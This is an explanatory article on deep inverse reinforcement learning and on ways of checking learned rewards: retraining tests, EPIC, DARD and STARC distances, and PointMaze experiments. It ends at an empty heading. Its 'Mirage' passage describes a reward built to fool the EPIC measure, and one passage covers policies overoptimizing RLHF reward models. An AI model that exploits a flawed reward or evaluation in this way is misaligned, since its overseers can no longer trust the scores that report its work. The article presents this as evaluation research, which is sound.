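# Which rewards deep inverse reinforcement learning recovers: the experimental evidence

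## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The user normally has to write a reward function first, which is a rule that scores each state or move. Inverse reinforcement learning instead takes demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or machine that already does the task well, and infers a reward function that would explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as a way to acquire a skill from an expert or to find out what reward a natural system optimizes.

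Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing in practice because good rewards are hard to write by hand. Even a robot that pushes a peg into a hole while watching through a camera needs a non-trivial reward function, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Behavioral cloning avoids the need for a reward by copying the demonstrator's actions directly, but the copied policy is tied to the situation it came from. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, illustrate this with drivers on a road network. A copied policy has to store what to do at every junction for every destination, while a reward function only has to score the roads, and a planner can work out any route from the scores. With 1,000 junctions and four roads out of each, the policy needs four million numbers and the reward function needs four thousand. Ng and Russell,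 quoted by Sapora and colleagues, argued that rewards are the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reusable reward. A new agent trained on that reward should reproduce the demonstrated behavior, preferably in a changed environment too.

### A robot in a corridor

For example, a robot might move along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 4. The cell it occupies is the state $s$. At each step it takes an action $a$, which is left, right or stay. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. Here they are deterministic, so "right" in cell 2 always leads to cell 3, and walking into a wall leaves the robot where it was. The ground-truth reward is 1 for every step that the robot begins in the dock and 0 for every other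 step. In experiments in this field, the demonstrator is trained on the ground-truth reward, so the experimenter knows it but hides it from the learning algorithm.

Later rewards count for less. With a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its size, and the return is the discounted sum

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

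With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that sits in the dock forever gets a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to walk right and then stay put.

The literature often uses three more quantities. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return of an optimal robot starting from state $s$: 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 for cells 1 to 4. $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. In cell 2 it is 8.1 for right, 7.29 for stay and 6.56 for left. The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is an action's return minus the best action's return, so in cell 2 it is 0 for right, −0.81 for stay and −1.54 for left.

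### The demonstrator as a noisy optimizer

Inverse reinforcement learning is given every part of the robot's decision problem except the reward, plus some recordings of the robot, and tries to infer the reward. To do this, an algorithm needs a model of how the robot's behavior depends on its reward. Assuming that the robot always acts optimally is a poor model, because a single stray step would then rule out the true reward.

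Most current methods use the maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It treats the demonstrator as an agent that maximizes its return plus a bonus for randomness (the entropy of its action choices). Such an agent prefers better actions but gives every action some probability. The resulting policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a),$$

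with $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $s'$ is the next state. In other words the policy is proportional to $\exp(Q)$. These are "soft" versions of $Q$ and $V$: they include future randomness bonuses, and a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one. Solving the equations for the corridor gives a robot that, in cell 2, goes right about 69% of the time, stays 22% of the time and goes left a little under 10% of the time.

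Learning the reward then becomes a maximum-likelihood problem: find the reward parameters $\theta$ under which the recordings are most probable. The gradient that Gleave and Toyer derive is a difference of two averages,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

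If the demonstrator spends more time in the dock than the policy $\pi_\theta$ that the current reward produces, the update raises the dock's score. If the demonstrator spends less time there, the update lowers it. The updates stop when the demonstrator's and the policy's averages match. For rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, this is the same as choosing the most random policy among those that match the demonstrator's average features. That justification no longer applies when a neural network replaces the weighted sum. The method can still be interpreted as maximum likelihood estimation, and Gleave and Toyer say only that it still appears to work well in practice.

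The full name of the model is maximum *causal* entropy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) defines "causal" to mean that each action depends only on past states, not on what happens later. This matters when the dynamics involve chance. In an example that Gleave and Toyer simplify from Ziebart's thesis, an agent can take a long safe path to a goal, or a shortcut that ends half the time at the goal and half the time in a state worth −100. The older, non-causal version treats the agent as able to choose the lucky outcome for a small fixed penalty, and with heavy enough discounting it predicts the shortcut. The two versions are equivalent when the dynamics are deterministic, which most of the neural-network methods below assume.

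### Why demonstrations do not fix the reward

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration if we assume only that the expert acts optimally. This is the simplest example of a wider problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes inverse reinforcement learning as inherently ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain the expert's behavior.

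Some of the ambiguity comes from states that the demonstrator never visits. Suppose every recording starts in cell 2 and the robot walks straight to the dock. If we change the reward so that cell 1 gives 0.85 per step, turning back from cell 2 to stay in cell 1 is worth 7.65, against 8.1 for walking to the dock, so the recordings are optimal under both the original reward and the new one. But under the new reward, a robot that starts in cell 1 does better to stay there forever (8.5) than to walk to the dock (8.14).

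The rest of the ambiguity would remain even if the recordings covered every state. The simplest example is the reward's scale. Multiplying the reward by five multiplies every return by five and doesn't change the optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer note that scale does affect the policy under the maximum-entropy model, because the randomness bonus stays the same size while the reward grows. If the reward at the dock is 2 instead of 1, the corridor robot goes right from cell 2 about 87% of the time instead of 69%. The demonstrator's randomness therefore gives some information about scale, if the model of that randomness is right.

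Adding a constant $k$ to the reward at every step adds $k/(1-\gamma)$ to every infinite return, so it does not change their ranking. But many simulated tasks end early, for instance when a robot falls over, and much code implicitly treats the reward after the end as zero. A positive constant then rewards the agent for staying upright, and a negative one rewards it for ending the episode. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues that a fixed positive reward per step is enough to get seemingly competent behavior from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Some network architectures can only output rewards of one sign, so an algorithm may appear to solve such a task whatever reward it learned. Gleave and Toyer advise comparing methods on episodes of fixed length.

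The ambiguity that causes most of the trouble is potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, took an arbitrary function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and added its discounted change to the reward:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The optimal policy does not change. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory. Each state after the first contributes $+\gamma^{t}\Phi(s_t)$ when the agent arrives and $-\gamma^{t}\Phi(s_t)$ when it leaves, and the two cancel:

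$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma < 1$, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows. The remaining term depends only on the agent's starting state, which its actions cannot change.

In the corridor, let $\Phi$ be the number of cells to the robot's left: 0, 1, 2 or 3. Walking from cell 1 to the dock gives discounted bonuses of 0.9, 0.72 and 0.567, which total 2.187. Every step in the dock then gives $0.9 \times 3 - 3 = -0.3$, and the discounted sum of these penalties is −2.187. The bonuses and penalties cancel, as they would on any other path from cell 1. If episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is left over. Sapora and colleagues, who work without discounting, remove it by adding a term on the last step that returns the potential to its starting value.

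A bonus without this structure can keep the robot from finishing its task. If the robot gets a reward of 3 for every step to the right, with no matching penalty for going back, it will shuttle between cells 3 and 4 forever. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses of this kind. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any transformation other than positive scaling and potential-based shaping may lead to suboptimal policies. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues extended the result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

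The maximum-entropy model does not remove this ambiguity. Shaping lowers the soft $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action, which lowers the soft $V(s)$ by the same amount, and the policy depends only on the difference. So even exact knowledge of the demonstrator's policy in one environment cannot separate a reward from its shaped versions. The version with $\Phi = V$, the value function, often appears in what neural networks learn. In the corridor, this shaped reward for cell 2 is 0 for right, −0.81 for stay and −1.54 for left, which is exactly the advantage. An agent with this reward need not look ahead, since the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. That makes the reward very easy to learn from in the environment for which $V$ was computed.

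Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning handles the ambiguity differently, by keeping all the compatible rewards and giving each a probability. When Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022, nobody had made it work beyond fairly simple environments such as small grids.

### The adversarial loop

In a corridor with four cells, a computer can solve for the maximum-entropy policy exactly. In a simulated walking robot, with continuous joint angles and no known formula for the dynamics, it cannot. The dominant way around this borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images while a classifier tries to separate them from real ones. In adversarial imitation the policy takes the place of the image generator, and a classifier, the discriminator, tries to separate its behavior from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*,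 introduced the method now known by the initials GAIL. Its training loop has three steps:

1. Run the current policy (the learner policy) in the environment and record what it does.
2. Update the discriminator with one gradient step, so that it separates these recordings from the demonstrations a little better.
3. Update the policy with one step of reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's output as the reward, and go back to step 1.

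The discriminator in GAIL is an unstructured network $D(s,a)$ that outputs any number between 0 and 1, with high values meaning "probably the learner". The policy minimizes the cost $\log D(s,a)$, which is equivalent to maximizing the reward $-\log D(s,a)$. An action that the discriminator rates 0.9 earns about 0.1, and one that it rates 0.1 earns about 2.3. The policy is trained with trust region policy optimization, which limits how much it can change in each update. Ho and Ermon questioned why imitation should require recovering a reward, and designed GAIL to learn a policy directly.

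Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did want the reward. Their method, AIRL, keeps the loop and changes the discriminator to

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Only $f$ is a trained network here; the algorithm reads $\pi(a \mid s)$ off the learner policy and fills it in. The labels are also the other way round from GAIL, with values near 1 meaning "probably the demonstrator". The policy receives $\log D - \log(1-D)$, and since $D/(1-D)$ equals $\exp f / \pi$, this comes to

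$$\hat r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Summed over a trajectory, $\hat r$ is the return under $f$ plus the randomness bonus, which is the objective of the maximum-entropy model with $f$ as the reward. For example, suppose $f$ is −0.37 for "right" in cell 2, the logarithm of the demonstrator's 69%. A learner that goes right half the time gets $\hat r = 0.32$ for doing so, and one that goes right 90% of the time gets −0.27, so the signal pushes the learner towards 69% from either side. The candidate for the recovered reward is $f$, or a part of it, since Fu and colleagues go on to split $f$ into a reward term and a shaping term.

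GAIL offers no comparable candidate for the recovered reward. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, GAIL's discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so Fu and colleagues call it unsuitable as a reward. Gleave and Toyer describe the link between AIRL and the maximum-entropy model as far from exact, because the discriminator's objective matches the model's only without discounting, yet people routinely use AIRL with discounting. There is also no guarantee that training reaches the optimum at which the theory applies.

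### Solving the policy problem fully or in small steps

The older algorithms and the adversarial ones differ in how much policy training they do for each version of the reward. Ziebart's maximum-entropy algorithm computes the optimal policy for the current reward, compares that policy with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward, and repeats. This takes an enormous amount of computation when finding each optimal policy requires a complete run of reinforcement learning. Guided cost learning, introduced by Chelsea Finn and colleagues in 2016, performs only a few steps of policy training after each reward update and corrects for the unfinished policy by reweighting its samples. GAIL and AIRL take a small policy step after each reward update, without that correction. Ho and Ermon report that all of GAIL's training used about as many environment samples as training the expert from the true reward,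 or roughly one reinforcement learning run in total instead of one per reward update.

The older scheme optimizes a policy from start to finish against each reward. If the last policy behaves like the demonstrator, then the last reward has produced the demonstrator's behavior on its own. In GAIL and AIRL, a long sequence of rewards trains the learner policy, each changing it slightly, and the experimenter keeps only the last reward. That reward has only had to guide an almost finished policy, not one that starts from random movements. Sapora and colleagues conclude that with these methods one can no longer be sure that training from scratch on the recovered reward will match the expert.

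An experiment has two policies worth scoring. The learner policy is trained together with the reward. The experimenter trains the second policy afterwards, from random weights, on the frozen reward. Ho and Ermon scored the learner policy, which suited their aim, and on their harder simulated-physics tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. A learner policy can score that well even when the reward learned with it is useless for training a new policy from scratch.

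## How can a learned reward be checked?

Besides scoring the learner policy, researchers can test the reward itself in several ways. Each test compares the learned reward with the ground-truth reward, directly or through a policy, and can give misleading results.

| Test | What the experimenter does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Learner policy's score | Scores the policy that trained alongside the reward | That policy may do well even if the reward is useless to a new one |
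| Retraining test | Freezes the reward, trains a fresh policy on it and scores that policy by the ground truth | Training can fail on a good reward, and a wrong reward can produce the right behavior |
| Transfer test | Repeats the retraining test after changing the dynamics or layout | It covers only the changes that the experimenter tries |
| Correlation of episode returns | Scores the same episodes under both rewards and correlates the totals | Shaping distorts the totals when episodes start in different states |
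| Ranking of trajectories | Checks whether both rewards put good and bad trajectories in the same order | A reward can rank trajectories well and still be hard to learn from |
| Direct distance | Removes scale and shaping, then compares the rewards transition by transition | The answer depends on which transitions go into the comparison |

### Training a new policy on the reward

The retraining test is the most direct check, because people want a reward in order to train new policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call it the rollout method and trace it back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. It takes a lot of compute, since every reward needs at least one complete run of reinforcement learning. Its result also depends on both the reward and the algorithm that optimizes it, so the test gives a false negative if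 the algorithm fails on a reward that matches the ground truth. For example, if the corridor had 1,000 cells, with the dock at the far end, a new policy that starts with random moves would hardly ever reach the dock, so it would learn nothing, even from the ground-truth reward.

The optimizer can affect the result of a retraining test even when training works. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, trained policies in a simulation called Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers to a goal while dodging moving balls. Policies trained on the ground-truth reward had an average return of 9.6 per episode. The average was 12.0 both for policies trained on a shaped version of that reward and for policies trained on a neural network fitted to the shaped version. By the retraining test alone, the learned reward was better than the ground-truth reward,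 presumably because the shaping made it easier to learn from.

False positives are the more serious problem for this subject. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the algorithm learns the order A, C, B. A policy trained on the learned reward correctly goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the same reward goes to C, the state the user likes least.

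The retraining test cannot detect this error because it depends only on where the optimal policy goes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks measures of reward quality from weak to strong. The best-response distance, at the weak end, measures only whether the learned reward leads to an equally good best action. Measures at the strong end require the full structure of the reward or of the action values to match. The order A, C, B gets a perfect best-response score but fails the stronger measures.

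A transfer test can expose the error only if the new environment blocks A. If the experimenter moves the starting state or lengthens the path to A, the wrong reward still passes. Passing a transfer test is therefore evidence about one kind of change. To test other kinds, the experimenter has to try more environments, each with its own training runs.

### Comparing the returns of recorded episodes

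It takes much less computation to record a set of episodes, add up each episode's reward under both reward functions, and see whether the totals agree. Earlier papers compared these totals in scatter plots. Gleave and colleagues measured the agreement with a single number, the episode return correlation, which they used as a baseline for their own method.

Shaping makes this measure unreliable when episodes start in different places, because it subtracts the starting state's potential from each return. In the four-cell corridor, an optimal robot that starts in cell 1, 2, 3 or 4 gets a return of 7.29, 8.1, 9 or 10. If we shape the reward with the number of cells to the robot's left, the returns become 7.29, 7.1, 7 and 7. The two rewards have identical optimal policies, but their returns over these four episodes have a correlation of about −0.9. If all the episodes start in the same cell, the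 shift is constant and doesn't affect the correlation.

Rankings of trajectories share this weakness, since they also use returns, but they don't require training a policy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards with TAC, which measures how closely the learned reward and the ground truth agree in ranking a set of trajectories. In its environments, which have long tasks and continuous states, training any policy takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal one is intractable. TAC also covers every trajectory in the set, while a retrained policy produces only those the learned reward ranks highest. A set that included trajectories ending in B and in C would therefore expose the order A, C, B.

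This depends on a large and diverse set of trajectories, as the paper acknowledges. The paper aims only for rewards that agree with the ground truth, but inverse reinforcement learning also needs rewards that can train policies. The reward in the 1,000-cell corridor ranks every trajectory correctly and may still fail to train a policy.

### EPIC, a distance between rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing reward functions directly, without training a policy. Their method, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping from both rewards and then computes the correlation between the results.

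To remove shaping, EPIC converts each reward $R$ to a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are two independent draws from a fixed distribution over states, and $A$ is a draw from a fixed distribution over actions. The term $R(s,A,S')$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$. If shaping raises the potential of $s$ by 1, the reward for this move and the average both fall by 1, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

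The corridor shows the cancellation in numbers. Under the original reward, a step from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 0. Under the shaped version it earns 0.8. With uniform distributions over cells and actions, the shaped reward averages 0.35 for leaving cell 2, −0.65 for leaving cell 3, and 0.1 overall. The canonical value of the step is therefore

$$0.8 + 0.9(-0.65) - 0.35 - 0.9(0.1) = -0.225,$$

which is also what the original reward gives. Under both rewards, every move that ends in the dock has the canonical value 0.675 and every other move has −0.225.

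EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution, which the experimenter chooses, and computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation ignores scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. Unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0, which gives a distance of about 0.71. A distance of 0.6 is therefore a poor result, even though it is near the middle of the range.

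Gleave and colleagues compared two hand-written rewards, Path and Cliff, in a three-by-three gridworld. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so a retraining test could wrongly suggest that they are equivalent. If the floor is slippery, the optimal policy for Cliff takes a detour along the top row, losing 1 in reward, to avoid slipping into cells worth −4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

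Another check compared two rewards for a point mass, an agent that accelerates left or right along a line. One reward was given only near the origin, and the other was a shaped version of it. The EPIC distance between them was below 0.001. The distance based on the correlation of episode returns was 0.56, because the starting positions varied. Another baseline uses gradient descent to rescale and reshape one reward to match the other as closely as possible. It gave a distance of 0.58, because the descent did not find the closest match.

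EPIC also takes little compute. A quick version took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons in the point-mass task, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide. Gleave and colleagues estimated that training policies instead would have taken over four hours, even with only three seeds.

### What the regret bound guarantees

An EPIC distance limits the regret, which is the ground-truth return that an agent loses by following the learned reward's optimal policy instead of the ground truth's. The regret is at most

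$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the ground-truth reward. $K$ describes the coverage: if an optimal policy makes some transition up to 50 times as often as that transition appears in the coverage distribution, $K$ is 50. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret. This holds under any dynamics, including dynamics that the reward's training never involved, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter there.

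The bound is loose, though. In the corridor, with uniform coverage of every combination of cell, action and next cell, $K$ is 48. The bound then multiplies the distance by 7,680 and by the size of the reward, while the best possible return is only 10, so a distance of 0.01 would guarantee nothing. The bound can therefore show that a tiny distance is safe, but it cannot be used to make predictions from a moderate one.

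### Coverage, and a reward that fooled the measure

If the coverage distribution leaves out some transitions, their rewards may not affect the EPIC distance at all. The altered corridor reward that also gives 0.85 per step in cell 1 is at distance 0.41 from the original under uniform coverage of cells and actions. The distance is 0 if the coverage consists only of demonstrations that go from cell 2 to the dock, although a robot optimizing the altered reward would stay in cell 1 forever if it started there.

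Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. They used PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the ground truth except near one distant "mirage" state, where it pays more than the true goal does. Policies trained on it scored −30.4, against −5.2 for policies trained on the ground truth. The measured distance, multiplied by 1,000, depended on who had collected the transitions:

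- On rollouts of a policy that moves at random, it was 17.0, closer to the truth than any reward that the experimenters had learned from data.
- On rollouts of an expert, it was 0.05, the same as the estimated distance of the ground truth from itself.
- On rollouts that switched back and forth between the two policies, it was 397.

The mixture worked because the expert took the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it away from the goal. The 95% confidence interval for the random rollouts, 3.5 to 35.2, was a warning, but the expert rollouts gave none. Gleave and colleagues note that every black-box test has this limit, including the retraining test. They recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions.

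A related problem affects reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual comparison, by average reward on held-out prompts, hides disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which matter most once a policy starts to optimize the reward. The paper instead compares the whole distributions of rewards, after a standardization that treats rewards as equal if they order policies in the same way.

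### DARD and impossible transitions

The canonical form can be unreliable when the reward is a neural network. Because EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, the average reward for leaving cell 3 includes a jump from cell 3 to cell 1, which the robot cannot make. A hand-written reward returns a sensible number for such a jump, but a network trained only on real moves can return any number. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

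Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment's dynamics:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

$S'$ is now a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. Shaping still cancels, and nearly all the queries stay close to transitions that can happen. (The last term pairs $S'$ with a successor of $s'$, so it can still involve slightly unrealistic moves.)

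Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward that was correct on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on it did as well as policies trained on the shaped ground truth. The reward's distance from the ground truth was 0 under DARD and 0.642 under EPIC.

Learned rewards showed the same fault in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Policies trained on a network fitted to reward labels scored 82.3, close to the ground truth's 82.4, while policies trained on a network fitted to preference comparisons scored 32.8. With coverage from random actions, the EPIC distance to the ground truth was smaller for the preference network (165) than for the label network (182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 63.5 for the preference network and 49.7 for the label network. That gap is small given that the preference network's policies lost more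 than half the score, so these distances are better for ranking rewards than for predicting how well a policy will do.

DARD performs badly when neighboring transitions earn almost the same reward, because noise in the network then dominates the comparison. In the PointMaze task, it gave one learned reward a distance of 195, while EPIC gave 14.8. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, so that neighboring rewards differed more, DARD's distance fell to 16.3. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same after training, so unlike EPIC, it isn't robust to arbitrary changes in them.

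### STARC and the missing lower bound

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), including Gleave, criticize EPIC's regret bound because it grows with the size of the reward. They argue that what matters is regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. If the best policy earns 10.1 and the worst earns 10, a regret of 0.1 is the largest possible, however large the reward's values are.

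They also prove that EPIC has no lower bound, meaning that it can assign a positive distance to rewards that order all policies identically. For example, suppose that "right" from cell 3 reaches the dock 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for arriving and a reward of 0.8 for trying have the same expected value, so every policy has the same return under both. EPIC treats these rewards as different because their expected values would differ under other dynamics.

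STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that fixes the dynamics and removes differences of this kind as well as shaping. One version picks any policy $\pi$, such as uniformly random actions, estimates its value function $V^\pi$, and replaces the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

averaging over the next states that can follow $s$ and $a$. It then divides the result by its size and measures the distance between the two normalized rewards. The distance is 0 exactly when the rewards order all policies in the same way. A small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret.

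Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC's distance had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, DARD's 0.782 and STARC's 0.856. Because the rewards were random rather than learned by neural networks from demonstrations, the test leaves out the errors that motivated DARD.

STARC distances are harder to estimate in continuous tasks. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the ground-truth reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The maximum distance is 2, and the estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated ground truth. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but one could not tell from the value of 0.90 that the shaped reward was equivalent to the ground truth.

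A distance computed for fixed dynamics can also miss errors that matter when a reward is reused in another environment. For example, suppose a network that takes the state and action as inputs has learned the corridor's advantages. Its STARC distance from the ground truth is 0 in the corridor, because both rewards order all policies in the same way. But if someone swaps the robot's motors, so that "right" moves it left, a robot that starts in cell 2 and follows this reward drives into the far wall and stays there. The EPIC distance, with uniform coverage of cells and actions, is 0.38, so it does reveal the problem. Skalse and colleagues suggest computing STARC with the dynamics of the new environment, which works if the experimenter knows which environment is coming.

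### Work since 2025

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, argue that estimating value functions for STARC can take about as much computation as the policy training that direct distances were supposed to avoid. They also criticize EPIC and DARD for needing samples of most transitions. A ten-by-ten gridworld has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their own distance, SRRD, adds terms to the canonical form so that it tolerates missing transitions. They report that it finds more similarity between rewards from the same agent, and more difference between rewards from different agents, in tasks that include the video game StarCraft II. This is evidence that SRRD can tell agents apart, but not that it can predict whether a reward will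 train a good policy.

EPIC remains in use. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) lists several papers that assess rewards with it, and also trains a reward to minimize its EPIC distance from a target. A reward trained this way needs some other test, because the training directly minimized its EPIC distance.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances when data with ground-truth rewards are available, which is rare outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data and trusting the larger clusters of similar rewards, reasoning that several methods are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer. This argument is weaker when the methods share a flaw, as variants of one adversarial algorithm might.

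## Can a new policy be trained on the learned reward?

Often a new policy can't be trained successfully on the learned reward, even in the environment the demonstrations came from. Several groups have run the retraining test on rewards whose learner policies behaved well, and the new policies often did much worse than the learner policies. The dynamics, layout and task stayed the same, so they can't explain the difference.

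### Why a new policy can fail

The reinforcement learning algorithm may be too weak for the task. Experimenters can rule this out by training policies on the ground-truth reward with the same algorithm and settings. The learned reward may also be correct but hard to learn from, as in the 1,000-cell corridor.

Otherwise the reward itself is wrong, meaning the best policy under it is not the demonstrated one. Suppose the final reward in the four-cell corridor is 1 per step in the dock and 2 per step in cell 1. The learner policy stopped visiting cell 1 early in training, so later updates did not correct the reward there. From cell 2, the learner policy walks to the dock, as the demonstrator does, and collects 8.1 under this reward. A new policy starts with random moves, soon finds cell 1, and can collect 18 by staying there.

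To tell a wrong reward from one that is hard to optimize, an experimenter can score both the demonstrator and the new policy by the learned reward. In this example the new policy gets 18 and the demonstrator gets 8.1, so the optimizer worked and the reward is wrong. If the new policy had scored below 8.1, the optimizer would have missed a policy with a higher learned reward. Most of the experiments below score policies by the ground truth or the intended behavior, so they don't provide this comparison. The evidence that separates the two problems comes from small environments, where a computer can solve for the optimal policy exactly, and from direct comparisons of the learned reward with the ground truth.

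### PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues ran a well-controlled version of the test in PointMaze, where a wall stands between the agent and its goal. They trained experts on the ground-truth reward with the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) and recorded 100,000 steps of demonstrations from the best one. They then used AIRL to learn two rewards from these demonstrations, one that takes only the state as input and one that takes both the state and the action.

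AIRL's results vary a lot between runs, so the researchers ran it with five seeds and kept the run with the highest ground-truth return, which favors AIRL. They then froze that run's reward and trained nine new policies on it for a million steps each, using the PPO settings that had produced the experts.

Returns in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. The learner policies scored −5.43 with the state-only reward and −5.05 with the state-action reward, close to the −5.19 average of policies trained on the ground truth. The new policies averaged −27.3 and −30.7, close to the −30.4 scored by policies trained on Mirage, the deliberately misleading reward.

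The controls rule out a weak optimizer as the explanation. PPO solved the task with the ground-truth reward and also with a neural network trained to predict that reward from labeled transitions (−5.47). The network had two hidden layers of 32 units, like AIRL's reward network, so network size wasn't the obstacle either.

The comparison favors the labeled network, which trained for ten million steps with tuned settings, while AIRL got one million steps and mostly default settings. Gleave and colleagues say they wanted to evaluate distance measures, not reward learning algorithms. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well AIRL can do with careful tuning, but it does show that a learner policy can match the expert while the reward learned with it is useless for training another policy.

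The nine policies trained on the state-only reward had almost identical scores. The 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from −27.3 to −27.3, compared with −6.04 to −4.46 for policies trained on the ground-truth reward. Failed optimization usually gives different results from run to run, so it seems more likely that the learned reward leads every policy to the same wrong behavior. However, the scores would also be similar if all nine policies had got stuck near the start.

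The EPIC distances also suggest that the rewards were wrong. Gleave and colleagues computed them on the same random, expert and mixed transitions as for Mirage. The state-only reward was at distances of 0.57, 0.52 and 0.40 from the ground truth. The state-action reward was at 0.78, 0.93 and 0.89, further than an unrelated reward would be (about 0.71). On the expert transitions, 0.93 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.73, so after EPIC removes shaping, the state-action reward tends to be low where the ground truth is high.

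The returns of −30.7 show that the errors in the state-action reward matter in PointMaze itself. A large EPIC distance alone would not prove the reward useless there, because EPIC also counts errors that matter only under other dynamics, as it did for the corridor's advantages.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions that the learner policy makes, but not on the different transitions that a new policy makes while it learns. Their other measurements fit this explanation. They trained policies on versions of each reward saved during training, and the regret of these policies closely tracked the reward's distance from the ground truth. Regret and distance both fell more slowly and less steadily for AIRL than for the rewards learned from labels.

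### Walking robots

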